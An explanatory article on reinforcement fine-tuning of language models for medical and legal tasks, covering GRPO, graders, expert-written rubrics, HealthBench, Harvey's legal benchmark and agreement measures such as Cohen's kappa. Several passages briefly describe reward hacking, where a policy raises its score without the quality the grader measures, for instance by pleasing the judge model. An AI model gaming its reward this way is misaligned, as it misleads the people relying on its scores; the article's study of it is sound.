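# Expert graders and agreement between experts in reinforcement fine-tuning for medicine and law

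## Reinforcement fine-tuning and the part experts play in it

Reinforcement fine-tuning is further training for a language model that can already do a task to some degree. The model writes several answers to the same prompt, a scoring procedure gives each answer a number, and the training algorithm adjusts the model's weights so that answers like the high-scoring ones become more likely. This method doesn't require anyone to write example answers for the model to copy, but someone has to decide what earns a high score, and in medicine and law that usually takes a physician or a lawyer.

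Researchers call the model being trained the policy, because they treat it as a rule for producing answers. The grader is the procedure that scores those answers. It can be a short program, a second language model (called a model judge), or a mix of both. The experts are the physicians, lawyers and others whose professional judgement the score is supposed to reflect.

### One round of training

According to OpenAI's developer guide, *Reinforcement fine-tuning*, the platform cycles through a set of prompts, samples several responses to each, scores them with the grader and applies "policy-gradient updates". A policy gradient is the direction to change the model's weights in to raise the expected score. Algorithms differ in how they calculate that direction from the raw scores. A widely used one is group-relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which researchers at the Chinese company DeepSeek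 introduced in 2024. Its central step is simple enough to do by hand.

Suppose the prompt is a case history, and the policy writes four answers that each name a diagnosis and argue for it. The grader scores them 0.9, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.1. GRPO measures each answer against its own group:

advantage = (score − group mean) / group standard deviation

The mean is 0.5, so the deviations are 0.4, 0, 0 and −0.4. Their squares average 0.08, and the square root of that average is the standard deviation, about 0.283. Dividing each deviation by this gives advantages of about +1.41, 0, 0 and −1.41. The algorithm then raises the probability of every token (word or piece of a word) in the first answer and lowers the probability of every token in the last. The middle two answers push probabilities in neither direction. To keep the step small, the algorithm stops rewarding further movement in the same direction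 once a token's probability has moved by a set fraction, often 20%, and a penalty usually discourages the policy from drifting far from the model it started as. The policy then writes new answers and the process repeats.

Scores of 0.55, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.45 would have produced the same advantages, because dividing by the standard deviation removes the scale. When the scores stand for expert opinion, a small quirk in the grader can therefore change the policy as much as a real difference in quality. The advantage also applies to the whole answer, including the reasoning, so rewarding a correct diagnosis reached by bad reasoning reinforces the bad reasoning too.

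If all four answers get the same score, high or low, every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from that prompt. OpenAI similarly warns developers that reinforcement fine-tuning cannot improve a model that never succeeds at the task or one that already gets the maximum score.

Supervised fine-tuning, the simpler and older method, trains a model to reproduce example answers that someone has written. Training on preference comparisons uses judgements about which of two answers is better to make the model more likely to produce the preferred kind.

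### Why a diagnosis is harder to score than a sum

A program can check a model's numerical answer to a mathematics problem by comparing it with the correct one, and it can check code by running tests. Both checks take almost no time and give the same result when repeated, and neither requires a professional to judge each answer.

A diagnosis can be hard for a program to grade, even when it is only a word or two long, because the same condition can be worded in different ways. OpenAI's *Exploring Model Graders for Reinforcement Fine-Tuning* (2025), a worked example for developers, describes training o4-mini, a small reasoning model, to read a patient case and reply with a single phrase. A program that demands an exact match gives no credit to "gouty arthritis" when the expected answer is "gout", so OpenAI built a more lenient one that bases 85% of the score on overlap in wording and 15% on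 an exact match.

The softer program mostly measures similarity in spelling. It gave "gallstone ileus" 0.82 because the expected answer, "gall stone ileus", had an extra space. It gave "hypopituitarism", a hormone deficiency, 0.48 against "pituitary adenoma", a tumour, and "acute rheumatic fever" 0.22 against "postinfectious glomerulonephritis". A physician might mark both of the last two answers wrong, or might give hypopituitarism some credit because a pituitary adenoma can cause it, but would not give credit for shared letters. In the run that OpenAI inspected, 84 of 100 answers got less than full marks, a count that includes both real errors and differences in hyphens or spaces.

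A legal memo is even harder for a program to check against a reference answer, because two sound memos on the same facts can order their arguments differently, rely on different cases and even give different advice. A program can check that a cited case exists, but a lawyer has to judge whether the case supports the sentence that cites it.

One way around this is to change the task. Microsoft's *Reinforcement fine-tuning*, a guide to the same method on the company's cloud, points new users to a sample set of multiple-choice medical questions, which a program can score. But OpenAI warns against tasks in which a lucky guess earns the reward, and a blind guess among four options is right a quarter of the time. It recommends rewriting multiple-choice problems to take open-ended answers. That makes the score more informative, but grading the answers again requires someone who knows medicine.

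### What the experts do

Experts can come into the process in three places, and the work is different in each.

Experts can set the reference answers that the grader compares with the policy's output. They do this once per case, before training. In its medical example, OpenAI drew 100 training cases and 100 test cases from a public collection of 9,169 suitable cases, each with an answer attached. The company calls verifying such answers critical but says it will trust the dataset for the demonstration. That is reasonable in a tutorial, but in a real project, a wrong answer among the 100 training cases would push the policy toward the same mistake each time that case was used in training.

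Experts can write the grading criteria. In an example from OpenAI, which concerns corporate security rather than medicine, the model being trained answers questions about a fictional company's security arrangements. Half of the score comes from a program that checks a one-word verdict, and half from a model judge that follows written instructions to score the explanation between 0 and 1. An answer that is right but leaves out a detail about compliance reports gets 0.75, and one that claims encryption when the company's policy document doesn't mention it gets 0.5. Someone had to decide how much to deduct for a missing detail and for an unsupported assumption. In medicine, someone would have to decide how much an answer should lose for recommending the right drug without asking about kidney function, and it's hard to see who but a physician could do that. Such criteria often take the form of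 a rubric, a list of weighted points that an answer either meets or doesn't.

The experts' remaining job is to check the grader. They score a sample of the policy's answers without seeing the grader's scores, then compare the two sets. Microsoft also advises developers to watch the average reward on the training data and on separate validation data, and to treat a significant divergence as a sign of possible reward hacking, in which the score rises without the quality it was meant to measure. But the same grader produces both averages. If it scores confident phrasing too highly, for example, both will rise together without revealing the problem, so someone who can judge the answers still has to read them.

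No physician scores answers during training in any of these jobs, mostly because there are too many answers to score. OpenAI accepts up to 50,000 training examples. With four answers to each, one pass through the data needs 200,000 scores. At five minutes a score, that is nearly 17,000 hours, or about eight years of full-time work for one person. Even a small job, with 100 cases, four answers each and ten passes, needs 4,000 scores and more than 300 hours. Experts can't score the answers in advance either, because every update changes the policy and therefore the answers it writes next. Before training, they can instead put their judgement into a grader that runs without them, and then test whether it still gives the verdicts they would have given.

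### OpenAI's rule that experts must agree

OpenAI previewed the method with selected partners in December 2024 and then opened it to developers on o4-mini. Maginative's *OpenAI Brings Reinforcement Fine-Tuning and GPT-4.1 Nano Fine-Tuning in the API* lists the legal publisher Thomson Reuters as an early user, for analyzing legal documents. The summary table in OpenAI's guide gives medical diagnosis based on a patient's history and diagnostic guidelines, and finding relevant passages in case law, as suitable uses. The table also includes a condition: "Requires expert graders to agree on the ideal output from the model."

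The phrase "expert graders" is a little confusing, because the grader in the rest of the guide is software. The detailed advice later in the guide explains that developers should check whether qualified human experts agree on the answers. These experts should be conscientious and work independently, with access only to the instructions and information that the model gets. If their answers still differ, OpenAI says the task "may be too ambiguous" for the method and advises the developer to consider rewriting it or posing it differently.

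The experts must be conscientious so that careless slips don't count as disagreement. They must also work independently, so a consensus reached in a meeting doesn't pass the test, because a junior doctor may have deferred to a senior one. The limit on information is the least obvious qualifier and perhaps the most useful. A cardiologist who has examined the patient may well be right, but her answer doesn't show whether the written history, which is all the policy will see, is enough to go on. Likewise, if two lawyers disagree because each has assumed a different jurisdiction, the prompt is at fault, and adding a line that states the jurisdiction may be enough to fix it.

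The guidance is inconsistent about how strict the rule is. The table uses the word "requires", while the detailed advice says only that the method "works best with unambiguous tasks". OpenAI's *Reinforcement fine-tuning use cases*, a companion page, is stricter and says that the task must be clear and have verifiable answers. The test does not specify how many experts are needed or what level of agreement counts as convergence.

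It also concerns only the ideal answer, but most answers a grader scores during training fall short of it. In the worked group above, the gap between 0.5 and 0.1 mattered as much as the gap between 0.9 and 0.5. Two physicians could agree on the best diagnosis for that case and still disagree about which of the wrong diagnoses was worse.

### Where the practice stands

OpenAI is now closing the platform for which it wrote the rule. According to OpenAI's *Deprecations*, organisations that had never run fine-tuning have been unable to start since 7 May 2026. On 2 July, OpenAI extended the restriction to organisations that had not used a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days. The remaining customers can create new jobs until 6 January 2027. TecAdmin's later *GPT-5, GPT-5 mini and o3 Shutdown on 11 Dec 2026* (2026) gives that last date as 15 December 2026. The January date is better supported,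 because OpenAI still gave it in November and a customer who quoted the company's email in the forum thread *OpenAI’s self-serve fine-tuning availability* gives the same date.

OpenAI's reinforcement fine-tuning probably ended sooner. It supported only o4-mini, and OpenAI had scheduled that model and its fine-tuned versions for shutdown on 23 October 2026. The shutdown appears to have gone ahead. TecAdmin lists o4-mini among the models shut down that day, and by November OpenAI no longer listed it among upcoming shutdowns. *Fim de uma era* (Batista, 2026) also reports that OpenAI carried out the October shutdowns, though the models it names are older ones from the GPT-4 and o1 families. Unless OpenAI has since opened the method to another model, its customers have had no model to use it on since then, and any medical or legal model they had trained on o4-mini through OpenAI's platform stopped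 working when o4-mini did.

By contrast, Microsoft (2026) announced in April that customers could train o4-mini from more than 13 regions of its Azure cloud and use three more models as judges. By May, o4-mini was generally available for reinforcement fine-tuning on Microsoft's service, and GPT-5 was in private preview. Both are OpenAI models with shutdown dates on OpenAI's own service, so it is unclear how long Microsoft will keep offering them for training. Open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, don't depend on a vendor in this way. A hospital or law firm with enough computing power can run GRPO on one of them with its own grader, but it will face the same problem of getting its experts' judgement into the score.

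## How an expert's judgement becomes a reward

A grader has to reduce what an expert knows about a case to one number per answer. The most mechanical graders need only the correct answer from the expert. Rubrics require much more from the expert and preserve more of their judgement, but never all of it.

### Exact matches and overlap

The string check, the first tool in OpenAI's platform reference page on scoring, *Graders*, gives an answer 1 if it exactly matches the expert's and 0 if it doesn't. This score preserves the expert's verdict, but not how sure she was, what else she would have accepted or why she ruled out the alternatives.

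A correct answer can fail because its wording differs from the expected answer, as with "gouty arthritis" and "gout". Harvey, which sells AI tools to law firms, had the same problem on LegalBench, a collection of 162 short legal tasks, where "the mark is fanciful" fails if the expected answer is "fanciful". Harvey addressed this by making its model reply in a fixed format.

Exact matching works poorly when the answer is a list. OpenAI's examples of early uses of reinforcement fine-tuning include two such tasks, assigning ICD-10 codes (the standard codes for diagnoses) and extracting excerpts that support a legal claim. For extraction work, OpenAI suggests continuous measures such as F1, which combines precision, the share of the policy's items that are on the expert's list, with recall, the share of the expert's items that the policy found.

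F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Suppose an expert assigns four codes to a hospital stay: J18.9 (pneumonia), I48.91 (atrial fibrillation), E11.9 (type 2 diabetes) and Z79.01 (long-term use of blood thinners). The policy returns J18.9, E11.9 and I10 (high blood pressure). Two of its three codes are right, so precision is 2/3. It found two of the expert's four, so recall is 1/2. F1 is therefore about 0.57. A grader that required the whole list to match exactly would have given 0.

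The partial credit helps training because a nearly complete list scores higher than a very poor one. But F1 treats every code as equally important and doesn't distinguish close mistakes from serious ones, so the reward loses that part of the expert's judgement. A policy that found the fibrillation and the diabetes but missed the pneumonia would also get 0.57, even if pneumonia was the reason for the hospital stay. A slightly wrong diabetes code lowers the score as much as an invented disease.

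Grading excerpts also requires a rule for when two passages match. Harvey used a common one when it tested its model on CUAD, a set of 510 commercial contracts in which legal experts marked 41 kinds of clause. A retrieved passage counts as correct if its Jaccard similarity to the expert's passage is at least 0.5. Jaccard similarity is the number of words the two passages share, divided by the number of words that appear in either. If a lawyer marks a 40-word clause whose last 12 words are an exception, a model that returns only the first 28 words has a similarity of about 0.7 and gets full credit, even though the client's case may depend on the exception.

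### A model judge with a reference answer

A model judge can compare meanings instead of words. Under OpenAI's sample instruction, the judge gives 1 for an exact match with the reference answer, 0.5 for an answer "somewhat similar in meaning" and 0 for anything else. The expert can therefore write her reference answer as she would write to a colleague, but the judge determines which differences matter.

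A question in *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) shows the risk of grading an answer by its similarity to a reference. It asks how much sodium bicarbonate a 65-kilogram man with dangerously acidic blood should get in the first four hours. The reference answer calculates a full correction of 780 milliequivalents (mEq, a unit of chemical quantity) but recommends only about 150 at first, because correcting too fast can cause harm. An answer that does the same arithmetic and recommends all 780 would share most of its content with the reference. A physician would fail that answer, but a judge looking for similarity might give it half marks, because nothing in the reference indicates that the dose is the part that must be right.

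Even so, giving the judge a reference answer can improve training. Gunjal and colleagues at the data company Scale AI trained the small open-weight model Qwen2.5-7B with several kinds of reward. They tested it on 1,000 conversations from HealthBench, OpenAI's collection of health conversations with physician-written rubrics. The model scored 23.9% when trained with a judge that rated each answer from 1 to 10 without a reference, and 31.7% when the judge compared each answer with a reference.

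### Scoring criterion by criterion

With a rubric, the expert sets the weights in advance, and the judge, human or model, only checks each criterion. The usual formula is:

score = sum of the weights of all criteria met / sum of the positive weights

A criterion with a negative weight describes a fault, so an answer "meets" it by having the fault. The denominator of the score includes only the positive weights. An answer that meets every positive criterion and has no faults therefore scores 1, and an answer whose faults outweigh the positive criteria it meets scores below 0.

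In an invented case, a 58-year-old man writes that he has had a tight pain in his chest for 40 minutes and is sweating. Answer A tells him only to call an ambulance now. Answer B tells him to call an ambulance and to chew an aspirin unless he is allergic, but adds that the pain is probably a pulled muscle.

| Criterion | Weight | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tells him to call an ambulance now | +10 | met | met |
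| Advises an aspirin unless he is allergic | +6 | not met | met |
| Explains why these symptoms are worrying | +4 | not met | not met |
| Says the pain is probably muscular | −5 | not met | met |

The positive weights add up to 20. Answer B gets 10 + 6 − 5 = 11 points, or 0.55, and answer A gets 10 points, or 0.50, so B scores higher. Suppose another physician accepts all four criteria but thinks the false reassurance deserves −8, because it could persuade the man to wait. Answer B then gets 8 points, or 0.40, which is lower than A's score.

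GRPO magnifies this small difference. If these two answers were the whole group, one would have an advantage of +1 and the other −1 under either weighting, but each weighting would favour a different answer. With the weight at −5, training would make answer B more likely, including what it says about a pulled muscle. The two physicians could agree on whether every criterion was met and still train the policy in opposite directions.

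Adding up the points also gives each criterion a fixed value, whatever else the answer contains. The advice about aspirin earns 6 points even if the answer never mentions an ambulance, though a physician would probably give it less in that case.

*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a variant of the formula that gives an answer points for avoiding the fault in a negative criterion. With the weight at −5, answer A scores 15/25, or 0.60, and answer B scores 16/25, or 0.64. A blank reply scores 0.20 because it avoids the fault. The variant shifts and shrinks the scores of all answers to the same prompt by the same amounts, so their ranking and GRPO advantages stay the same. The published scores are different, though, so scores from the two formulas aren't comparable.

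*OpenAI's HealthBench in Action* (Ravichandran, Kumar and colleagues, 2025) describes a procedure that raises any score below 0 to 0. If a training grader did the same, a poor answer scoring −0.1 and a dangerous one scoring −0.4 would get equal rewards, so training would not favour the poor answer over the dangerous one.

### How physicians and lawyers wrote the criteria

OpenAI built HealthBench with 262 physicians from 60 countries and 26 specialties, according to HLTH (2025), a health-industry outlet. HealthBench contains 5,000 conversations, each with its own rubric, and 48,562 criteria in total, an average of just under ten per conversation. Physicians also set each criterion's weight, from −10 to +10.

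The rubrics are specific, and some are a little odd, because a rubric reflects the priorities of whoever wrote it, including personal ones. *OPD Before RL* (2026) reprints part of one for a user whose neck hurts from leaning over a phone. A response earns 9 points for direct advice on relieving the strain and improving posture, and 6 for suggesting less texting and more phone calls. It loses 5 for failing to say when to seek professional help, for instance if numbness develops. Many physicians would give sound advice without mentioning phone calls, and probably few would value that suggestion at two-thirds of the main advice.

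Ravichandran and colleagues reproduce another rubric, for a question about a haemophilia patient whose bleeding won't stop. An answer gets +10 for telling the user to call for help in the first sentence or two, and −10 for failing to direct the user to emergency help. The other two criteria are worth +7 and +8. The answer they scored recommended fluids but never said to call anyone, so it got 7 − 10 = −3 points out of a possible 25. That one omission lowered the score by 20 points. The physician may have wanted this, since nothing else in the answer matters as much, but counting the omission twice makes its real weight hard to see.

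OpenAI also had physicians check whether answers met HealthBench's 34 consensus criteria, which a panel of physicians had agreed on and which cover recurring matters such as emergency referral. Borgohain and Mariathas (2026), in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, count 60,896 of these verdicts from 186 physicians. The verdicts don't cover the thousands of criteria that physicians wrote for single conversations. *RubricsTree* (2026) uses the conversations with consensus criteria for reinforcement learning because agreed criteria should make the reward steadier, but it calculates the reward from its own yes-or-no rubrics.

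Scale AI set stricter rules for *PRBench*, a similar collection for law and finance. Akyürek, Gosai and colleagues (2025) recruited 182 professionals, and everyone who worked on the legal part had a law degree. The professionals wrote 500 legal and 600 financial tasks based on their own work or clients' questions, with 10 to 30 criteria for each. Each criterion must test one thing and contain everything a judge needs to apply it. Criteria also must not overlap the way they do in the haemophilia rubric, because an answer would then lose points twice for the same mistake.

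PRBench's experts first choose one of six levels of importance, from "critically important" (+8 to +10) to "critically detrimental" (−8 to −10), and then choose a number within that level. In the chest-pain example, the choice was between −5, which is "detrimental" (for serious errors in an answer that is still broadly valid), and −8, which is "critically detrimental". Choosing the level first probably makes the numbers more consistent, but experts can still disagree about which level a false reassurance belongs in.

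A second expert then reviewed and edited each rubric, and an automated check screened it for breaches of the rules. Finally, experts who hadn't written the task marked each criterion "agree" or "disagree", and agreed with 93.9%. This is a limited test of agreement, because approving someone else's criterion is easier than coming up with the same one independently, and the reviewers weren't looking for missing criteria.

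### Letting a model write the rubric

Writing rubrics this way is expensive, and a training set may need thousands of them. *Rubrics as Rewards* tested a cheaper method. Gunjal and colleagues took about 20,000 medical questions that already had reference answers and had GPT-4o turn each answer into a rubric, with an average of 7.5 criteria. Experts contribute only the reference answers under this method, and some of those may have been written by a model, since the paper allows for references from "experts or stronger LLMs".

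The paper compares two ways of turning the criteria into a reward. In explicit aggregation, a model judge checks each criterion separately and a formula adds up the weights: 1.0 for an essential criterion, 0.7 for an important one, 0.3 for an optional one and 0.9 for avoiding a pitfall. In implicit, or holistic, aggregation, the judge receives all the criteria with their labels and gives the whole answer one rating from 1 to 10.

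The bicarbonate question shows how the explicit sum can go wrong. GPT-4o's rubric has two essential criteria (the formula and the dose of about 150 mEq), three important ones (the reason for a partial dose, the arithmetic and the patient's data), one optional one and one pitfall, with weights that add up to 5.3. A hypothetical short answer that recommends 150 mEq because fast correction is dangerous would get 2.6 of the 5.3, or 0.49. A longer one that shows the formula, the arithmetic and the patient's data but then orders the full 780 mEq could get 2.4, or 0.45. A physician would not score them so closely. A holistic judge can give the dose more weight than the working, but nobody can then trace which criteria produced the rating.

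Holistic aggregation did better overall. Compared with a judge that rated answers without a rubric or a reference, it gave the trained model relative gains of up to 31% on HealthBench and 7% on GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice science test. Its advantage over a judge with a reference answer was much smaller. GPT-4o-mini judged the answers both in training and on HealthBench, so some of the HealthBench gain may come from learning to produce answers that GPT-4o-mini tends to score highly. The GPQA-Diamond result doesn't have this problem because each question has a known answer.

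Gunjal and colleagues also compared rubrics from different sources, training on HealthBench conversations and testing on the 1,000 held-out conversations. Training with physicians' rubrics gave a score of 34.8%, compared with 35.9% for model-written rubrics based on reference answers and 32.0% for model-written rubrics without references. The difference between the first two scores is too small to mean much. The lower score without references suggests that much of the expert's contribution was already in the reference answer, and that the model writing the rubrics mainly had to reorganise it.

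In a separate comparison, removing the importance labels from model-written rubrics did not lower the score, which was 38.8% without labels and 37.2% with them. One weight decided the winner in the chest-pain example, but such effects can average out over thousands of criteria. These labels also came from a model, so the result provides little evidence about weights that physicians choose with care.

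*RubricBench* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) found a far larger gap between human-written and model-written rubrics. It used 1,147 pairs of answers with a known human preference, in general subjects such as coding and chat, not medicine or law. Two annotators wrote yes-or-no criteria for each task without seeing the answers, and a senior reviewer kept only the criteria they agreed on. Model judges then picked the better answer in each pair. DeepSeek-v3.2 was correct 38.8% of the time with no rubric, 57.8% with a rubric it had written itself, and 84.9% with the human rubric. GPT-5.1 gained about as much from the human rubric, going from 54.6% to 82.9%.

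The model-written rubrics were long, but the best of five methods recovered only 53.8% of the human criteria. With every method, more than half of the generated criteria matched nothing on the human list. In one task, a user asks what the savings will be on 120,000 over 30 years and gives no interest rate. The human rubric rewards asking for the rate, while the model's rewards a correct calculation, so an answer using a made-up rate of 3% scored higher than one that asked. The medical equivalent would be calculating a child's dose without asking for the child's weight.

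The two papers conflict less than they appear to. Zhang and colleagues' models worked from the question alone, while Gunjal and colleagues' best rubrics started from a reference answer. *RubricBench* also selected pairs in which the worse answer was longer, better formatted or more confident, or in which the reasoning was flawed. This selection is why judges without a rubric often did worse than chance, and it probably makes the gap larger than it would be on ordinary questions. Newer models may also have narrowed the gap. The evidence from medicine is more limited but supports the same conclusion. *RubricRAG* (2026) compared generated rubrics with the physicians' rubrics in HealthBench and found that models captured some of the general intent but missed the detailed clinical criteria. Showing the model rubrics for similar questions helped.

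For now, the safest shortcut seems to be having a model draft the rubric from an expert's answer and then having an expert correct it. The expert still has to add what the model tends to leave out, such as the question a careful physician would ask before answering.

### Harvey's benchmark and the models trained for it

The largest recent effort in law is Harvey's benchmark, usually called LAB. *Open-Sourcing Harvey’s Long Horizon Legal Agent Benchmark* (Grupen, Pereyra and Pereyra, 2026) introduced it with 1,250 tasks in 24 practice areas and more than 75,000 expert-written criteria. Each task gives an AI agent a short instruction, like one from a partner to an associate, and a folder of client documents, some of them irrelevant. The agent has to find the relevant material and write a memo or another finished document.

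One task concerns the purchase of a fictional software company for $458 million. The agent must find every contract clause that a change of ownership would trigger and advise on the risks in a memo. The rubric has 57 criteria on nine legal issues hidden in the documents. Some check a single fact, such as whether the memo states that a licence stops being exclusive after the sale. Others check whether the memo totals the financial exposure.

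LAB counts a task as complete only if the document meets every criterion, a rule Harvey calls all-pass grading. Grupen and colleagues argue that a report finding eight of ten risks is not 80% useful, because either of the missing risks could change the deal. The rubric pass rate, by contrast, is the share of individual criteria met.

The same model can score very high on one measure and very low on the other. Harvey's *Training a Legal Agent With Applied Compute* describes how the company and a partner trained the open-weight model GLM-5.1 on LAB. Harvey reports that the rubric pass rate rose from 85.3% to 91.3% and the all-pass rate rose from 5.9% to 12.6%, which means about seven in eight of the trained model's documents still failed the all-pass measure.

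Most of this gap arises because a document must meet every criterion to pass. The test set had 180 tasks and about 10,000 criteria, or roughly 55 per task. If each criterion passed independently 91.3% of the time, fewer than 1% of documents would pass all 55. Under the same assumption, the policy would need to meet nearly 99% of the criteria for half of the documents to pass. The actual share of documents that pass is higher than independence would predict, because failures cluster in some documents and others have none.

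All-pass grading preserves one part of a partner's judgement, that a single missed risk can make a memo unsafe to send. But it ignores how much each criterion matters, so a missing date fails the document just as a missed liability does. A document with one gap also scores the same as no document at all. Mistakes in the rubric or by the judge have a much larger effect on the score too. If a judge wrongly failed just 1% of the criteria that a document met, a perfect document with 55 criteria would pass only about 58% of the time. And if other lawyers rejected LAB's criteria as often as PRBench's reviewers rejected theirs, a typical rubric would contain about three criteria that a second lawyer wouldn't accept, and the document would have to meet those too.

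The rubric pass rate has the opposite weakness, because easy points can hide what a model has learned. Harvey's own breakdown of the GLM-5.1 gains only partly supports its claim that they reflect "real legal competence". The trained model newly met 243 criteria by giving exact figures and 70 by sticking to the source documents, and a law firm would care about both. It met another 185 because it had learned to save a finished file every time, which is necessary but isn't legal judgement.

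In August 2026, Harvey announced Tenet, a version of the open-weight model Kimi K3 that it trained with Fireworks AI on about 1,750 tasks built like LAB's. Harvey describes a reward with three main parts: the fraction of criteria met, the number of legal issues solved and a bonus for a perfect document. The tasks average 50 criteria each, and one pass through the training data produced more than 10,000 attempts, so a model judge had to give over 500,000 verdicts.

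The mixture suits Tenet's algorithm, a relative of GRPO that compares eight attempts at the same task. If all-pass were the only reward and the success rate were about 11%, the base model's rate on LAB, all eight attempts would fail at least 40% of the time and the policy would learn nothing from them. Rewarding the fraction of criteria met lets the policy learn from those attempts too, in line with OpenAI's advice to use "a smooth score, not a pass/fail stamp". The bonus then favours attempts that meet every criterion.

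The effect of counting solved issues is harder to predict. Suppose two memos on the software purchase each fail six of the 57 criteria, one with all six on a single issue and the other with one on each of six issues. If an issue counts as solved only when all its criteria pass, the first memo has eight solved issues and the second has three, so the first gets the higher reward. But the first memo may omit a risk entirely, while the second covers every risk and leaves out a few details. Many partners would prefer the second. Harvey hasn't published the weights of the three parts, so we can't tell how often this would matter.

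The reported results are good, though they come from the companies that built the model. Fireworks AI reports that Tenet had an all-pass rate of 19.7% on LAB tasks held out from training, against 10.8% for Kimi K3. Harvey took the Kimi K3 score from Vals, an outside evaluator, and ran Tenet itself, so the test conditions weren't identical. On a related set of 50 contract tasks, the rate rose from 9.3% to 11.3%, a gain of about one task.

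Fireworks AI also reports an improvement from 58.8% to 74.0% on APEX Agents, a test of corporate legal work that was not used in training. But according to Harvey's appendix, Kimi K3 scored 67.5% without extra training when run with Harvey's own software and tools, so only about 6.5 points of the improvement are attributable to training. On the hard questions in PRBench, where other lawyers had written the rubrics, Tenet scored 36.8% and Kimi K3 scored 36.0%, a difference that Harvey says is not statistically significant.

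## What agreement between experts means and how it is measured

Agreement is the degree to which experts who judge the same item independently give the same verdict. OpenAI's rule calls for agreement between experts but doesn't include a way to measure it. To measure agreement, a developer has to decide which verdicts to compare and then work out how many would match by chance.

### Four things experts can agree on

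Experts can agree on the final verdict, on whether an answer meets a criterion, on how much that criterion matters, and on which of two answers is better. They may agree on some of these and disagree on others.

Suppose an employer asks whether it can enforce a clause that bars a departing engineer from working for competitors for two years. Two lawyers read the file separately and both conclude that it probably can't. They then grade two memos that reach the same conclusion. One rubric criterion requires a warning that a court may shorten the ban instead of striking it out. Memo A mentions this in half a sentence near the end. The first lawyer marks the criterion as met, while the second doesn't think half a sentence counts as a warning. The first would give the criterion a weight of +4, and the second +9. But both prefer memo B, which spends a page on the risk and tells the employer what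 to do about it.

These lawyers would agree fully in a study that compared their conclusions or their choice of the better memo, but not in one that compared how they applied the rubric. In the chest-pain case, by contrast, the two physicians accepted every criterion but ranked the answers differently because they disagreed about one weight.

The kind of agreement that matters depends on the reward. With a reference answer, experts only need to agree on the final verdict, while a rubric also requires them to agree on the criteria and their weights. GRPO compares answers to the same prompt with each other, so experts ultimately need to agree on how to rank those answers.

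A published agreement figure may cover only one kind of judgment. HealthBench's criteria carry weights, but Borgohain and Mariathas point out that OpenAI compared the verdicts of physicians who only marked criteria as met or not met. Those verdicts don't show whether the physicians would have chosen the same weights or preferred the same answer.

### Percentage agreement and kappa

The simplest measure is the share of items on which two experts match:

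percentage agreement = items with the same verdict / all items

*Inter-Coder Agreement for Computational Linguistics*, by Artstein and Poesio, gives an example in which two people label 100 remarks from a conversation as statements or requests for information. They agree that 20 are statements and 50 are requests, so percentage agreement is 70%.

Some of those matches would have happened by chance. Two people who label at random will agree half the time with two equally likely categories, and a third of the time with three. Chance agreement is higher when one category is much more common than the others. If 95% of the remarks are statements and both people assign labels randomly at that rate, they will agree on 90.5% of the remarks.

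Cohen's kappa, which the psychologist Jacob Cohen introduced in 1960, corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

In the example, one person calls 30% of the remarks statements and the other 40%. If they labelled at random at those rates, both would say "statement" 0.3 × 0.4 = 12% of the time and "request" 0.7 × 0.6 = 42% of the time. Chance agreement is therefore 54%. The two people agreed 70% of the time, which is 16 points above chance out of a possible 46, so kappa is about 0.35. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means the agreement expected by chance, and a negative value means less agreement than chance.

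Cohen's kappa measures agreement between two experts who sort the same items into categories. For larger groups, researchers often use a version by Joseph Fleiss, which pools everyone's verdicts to estimate chance agreement instead of using a separate rate for each person. Fleiss also called his version kappa, which has caused confusion. In the example, pooling lowers the result only from 0.348 to 0.341.

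### Working out kappa for HealthBench

Borgohain and Mariathas report that physicians marked HealthBench's criteria as met 77% of the time and disagreed on 22.5% of cases, where a case is one criterion applied to one answer. These two rates are enough to calculate a rough pooled kappa.

If two physicians each said "met" 77% of the time at random, they would split whenever one said "met" and the other didn't:

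chance splits = 2 × 0.77 × 0.23 = 0.354

kappa = 1 − 0.225 / 0.354 = 0.36

The second line is the same formula rewritten in terms of disagreement. The physicians agreed on 77.5% of cases, but chance alone would have produced agreement on about 65%. They therefore disagreed on 22.5% of cases, a little over a third less than the roughly 35% expected by chance.

Borgohain and Mariathas do not report this kappa, which is calculated here from the published rates. The calculation assumes that two physicians reviewed each case, which is true of 94% of cases. The rest had up to five, and larger groups are more likely to include a disagreement, so the assumption makes kappa slightly too low. Using the paper's estimate that about 22% of pairs of physicians disagreed gives a kappa of 0.38.

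### Why kappa can be low when most verdicts match

Kappa depends on how common each verdict is as well as on how often experts disagree, which statisticians call the prevalence effect. If HealthBench's physicians had disagreed just as often but had marked only half of the criteria as met, chance would have produced disagreement in 50% of cases, and kappa would have been 0.55.

Kowalska, Holz and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges and Misinterpretations of Cohen's Kappa in Agreement Studies in Ophthalmology*, give an extreme example from veterinary medicine. Two specialists examined the left eyes of 60 dogs and decided whether each result should rule out breeding. They both approved 52 eyes, both rejected one and disagreed on seven. They agreed on 88% of the eyes, but kappa was only 0.18, because two examiners who approve nearly everything would agree on 86% by chance. When the researchers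 altered the data so that both examiners approved 27 eyes, both rejected 26 and still disagreed on seven, kappa rose to 0.77.

Kappa is still informative in such cases, and the 88% alone is misleading. The two specialists agreed about healthy eyes but hardly at all about bad ones, which the examination was meant to find. Of their nine rejections combined, only two were for the same eye.

The same thing could happen with a rubric criterion for a rare and dangerous fault. Suppose two physicians each flag three answers out of 100 as dangerous, and never the same ones. They agree on 94% of the answers, but kappa is about −0.03. A developer who saw only the 94% would think the criterion was reliable, even though the physicians have no shared idea of what a dangerous answer looks like.

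Some alternatives to kappa are less sensitive to prevalence, but they can hide this problem. One doubles the percentage agreement and subtracts 1, which would give our two physicians 0.88. Another is AC1, developed by the statistician Kilem Gwet. In *A comparison of Cohen's Kappa and Gwet's AC1*, some pairs of raters diagnosing personality disorders had an AC1 of 0.86 to 0.89 and a kappa of 0. Kappa can be exactly 0 when one rater makes a diagnosis once and the other never does, so disagreement about a single patient may explain such a result.

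Kappa is also unstable when one verdict is rare. Kowalska and colleagues' examiners disagreed on only one of the 58 right eyes of the same dogs, and kappa was 0.91. I would not conclude much from either figure alone. The most useful report gives the percentage agreement, kappa and the agreement on each verdict separately, so that readers can see whether the experts agree on the faults.

### Alpha and the intraclass correlation

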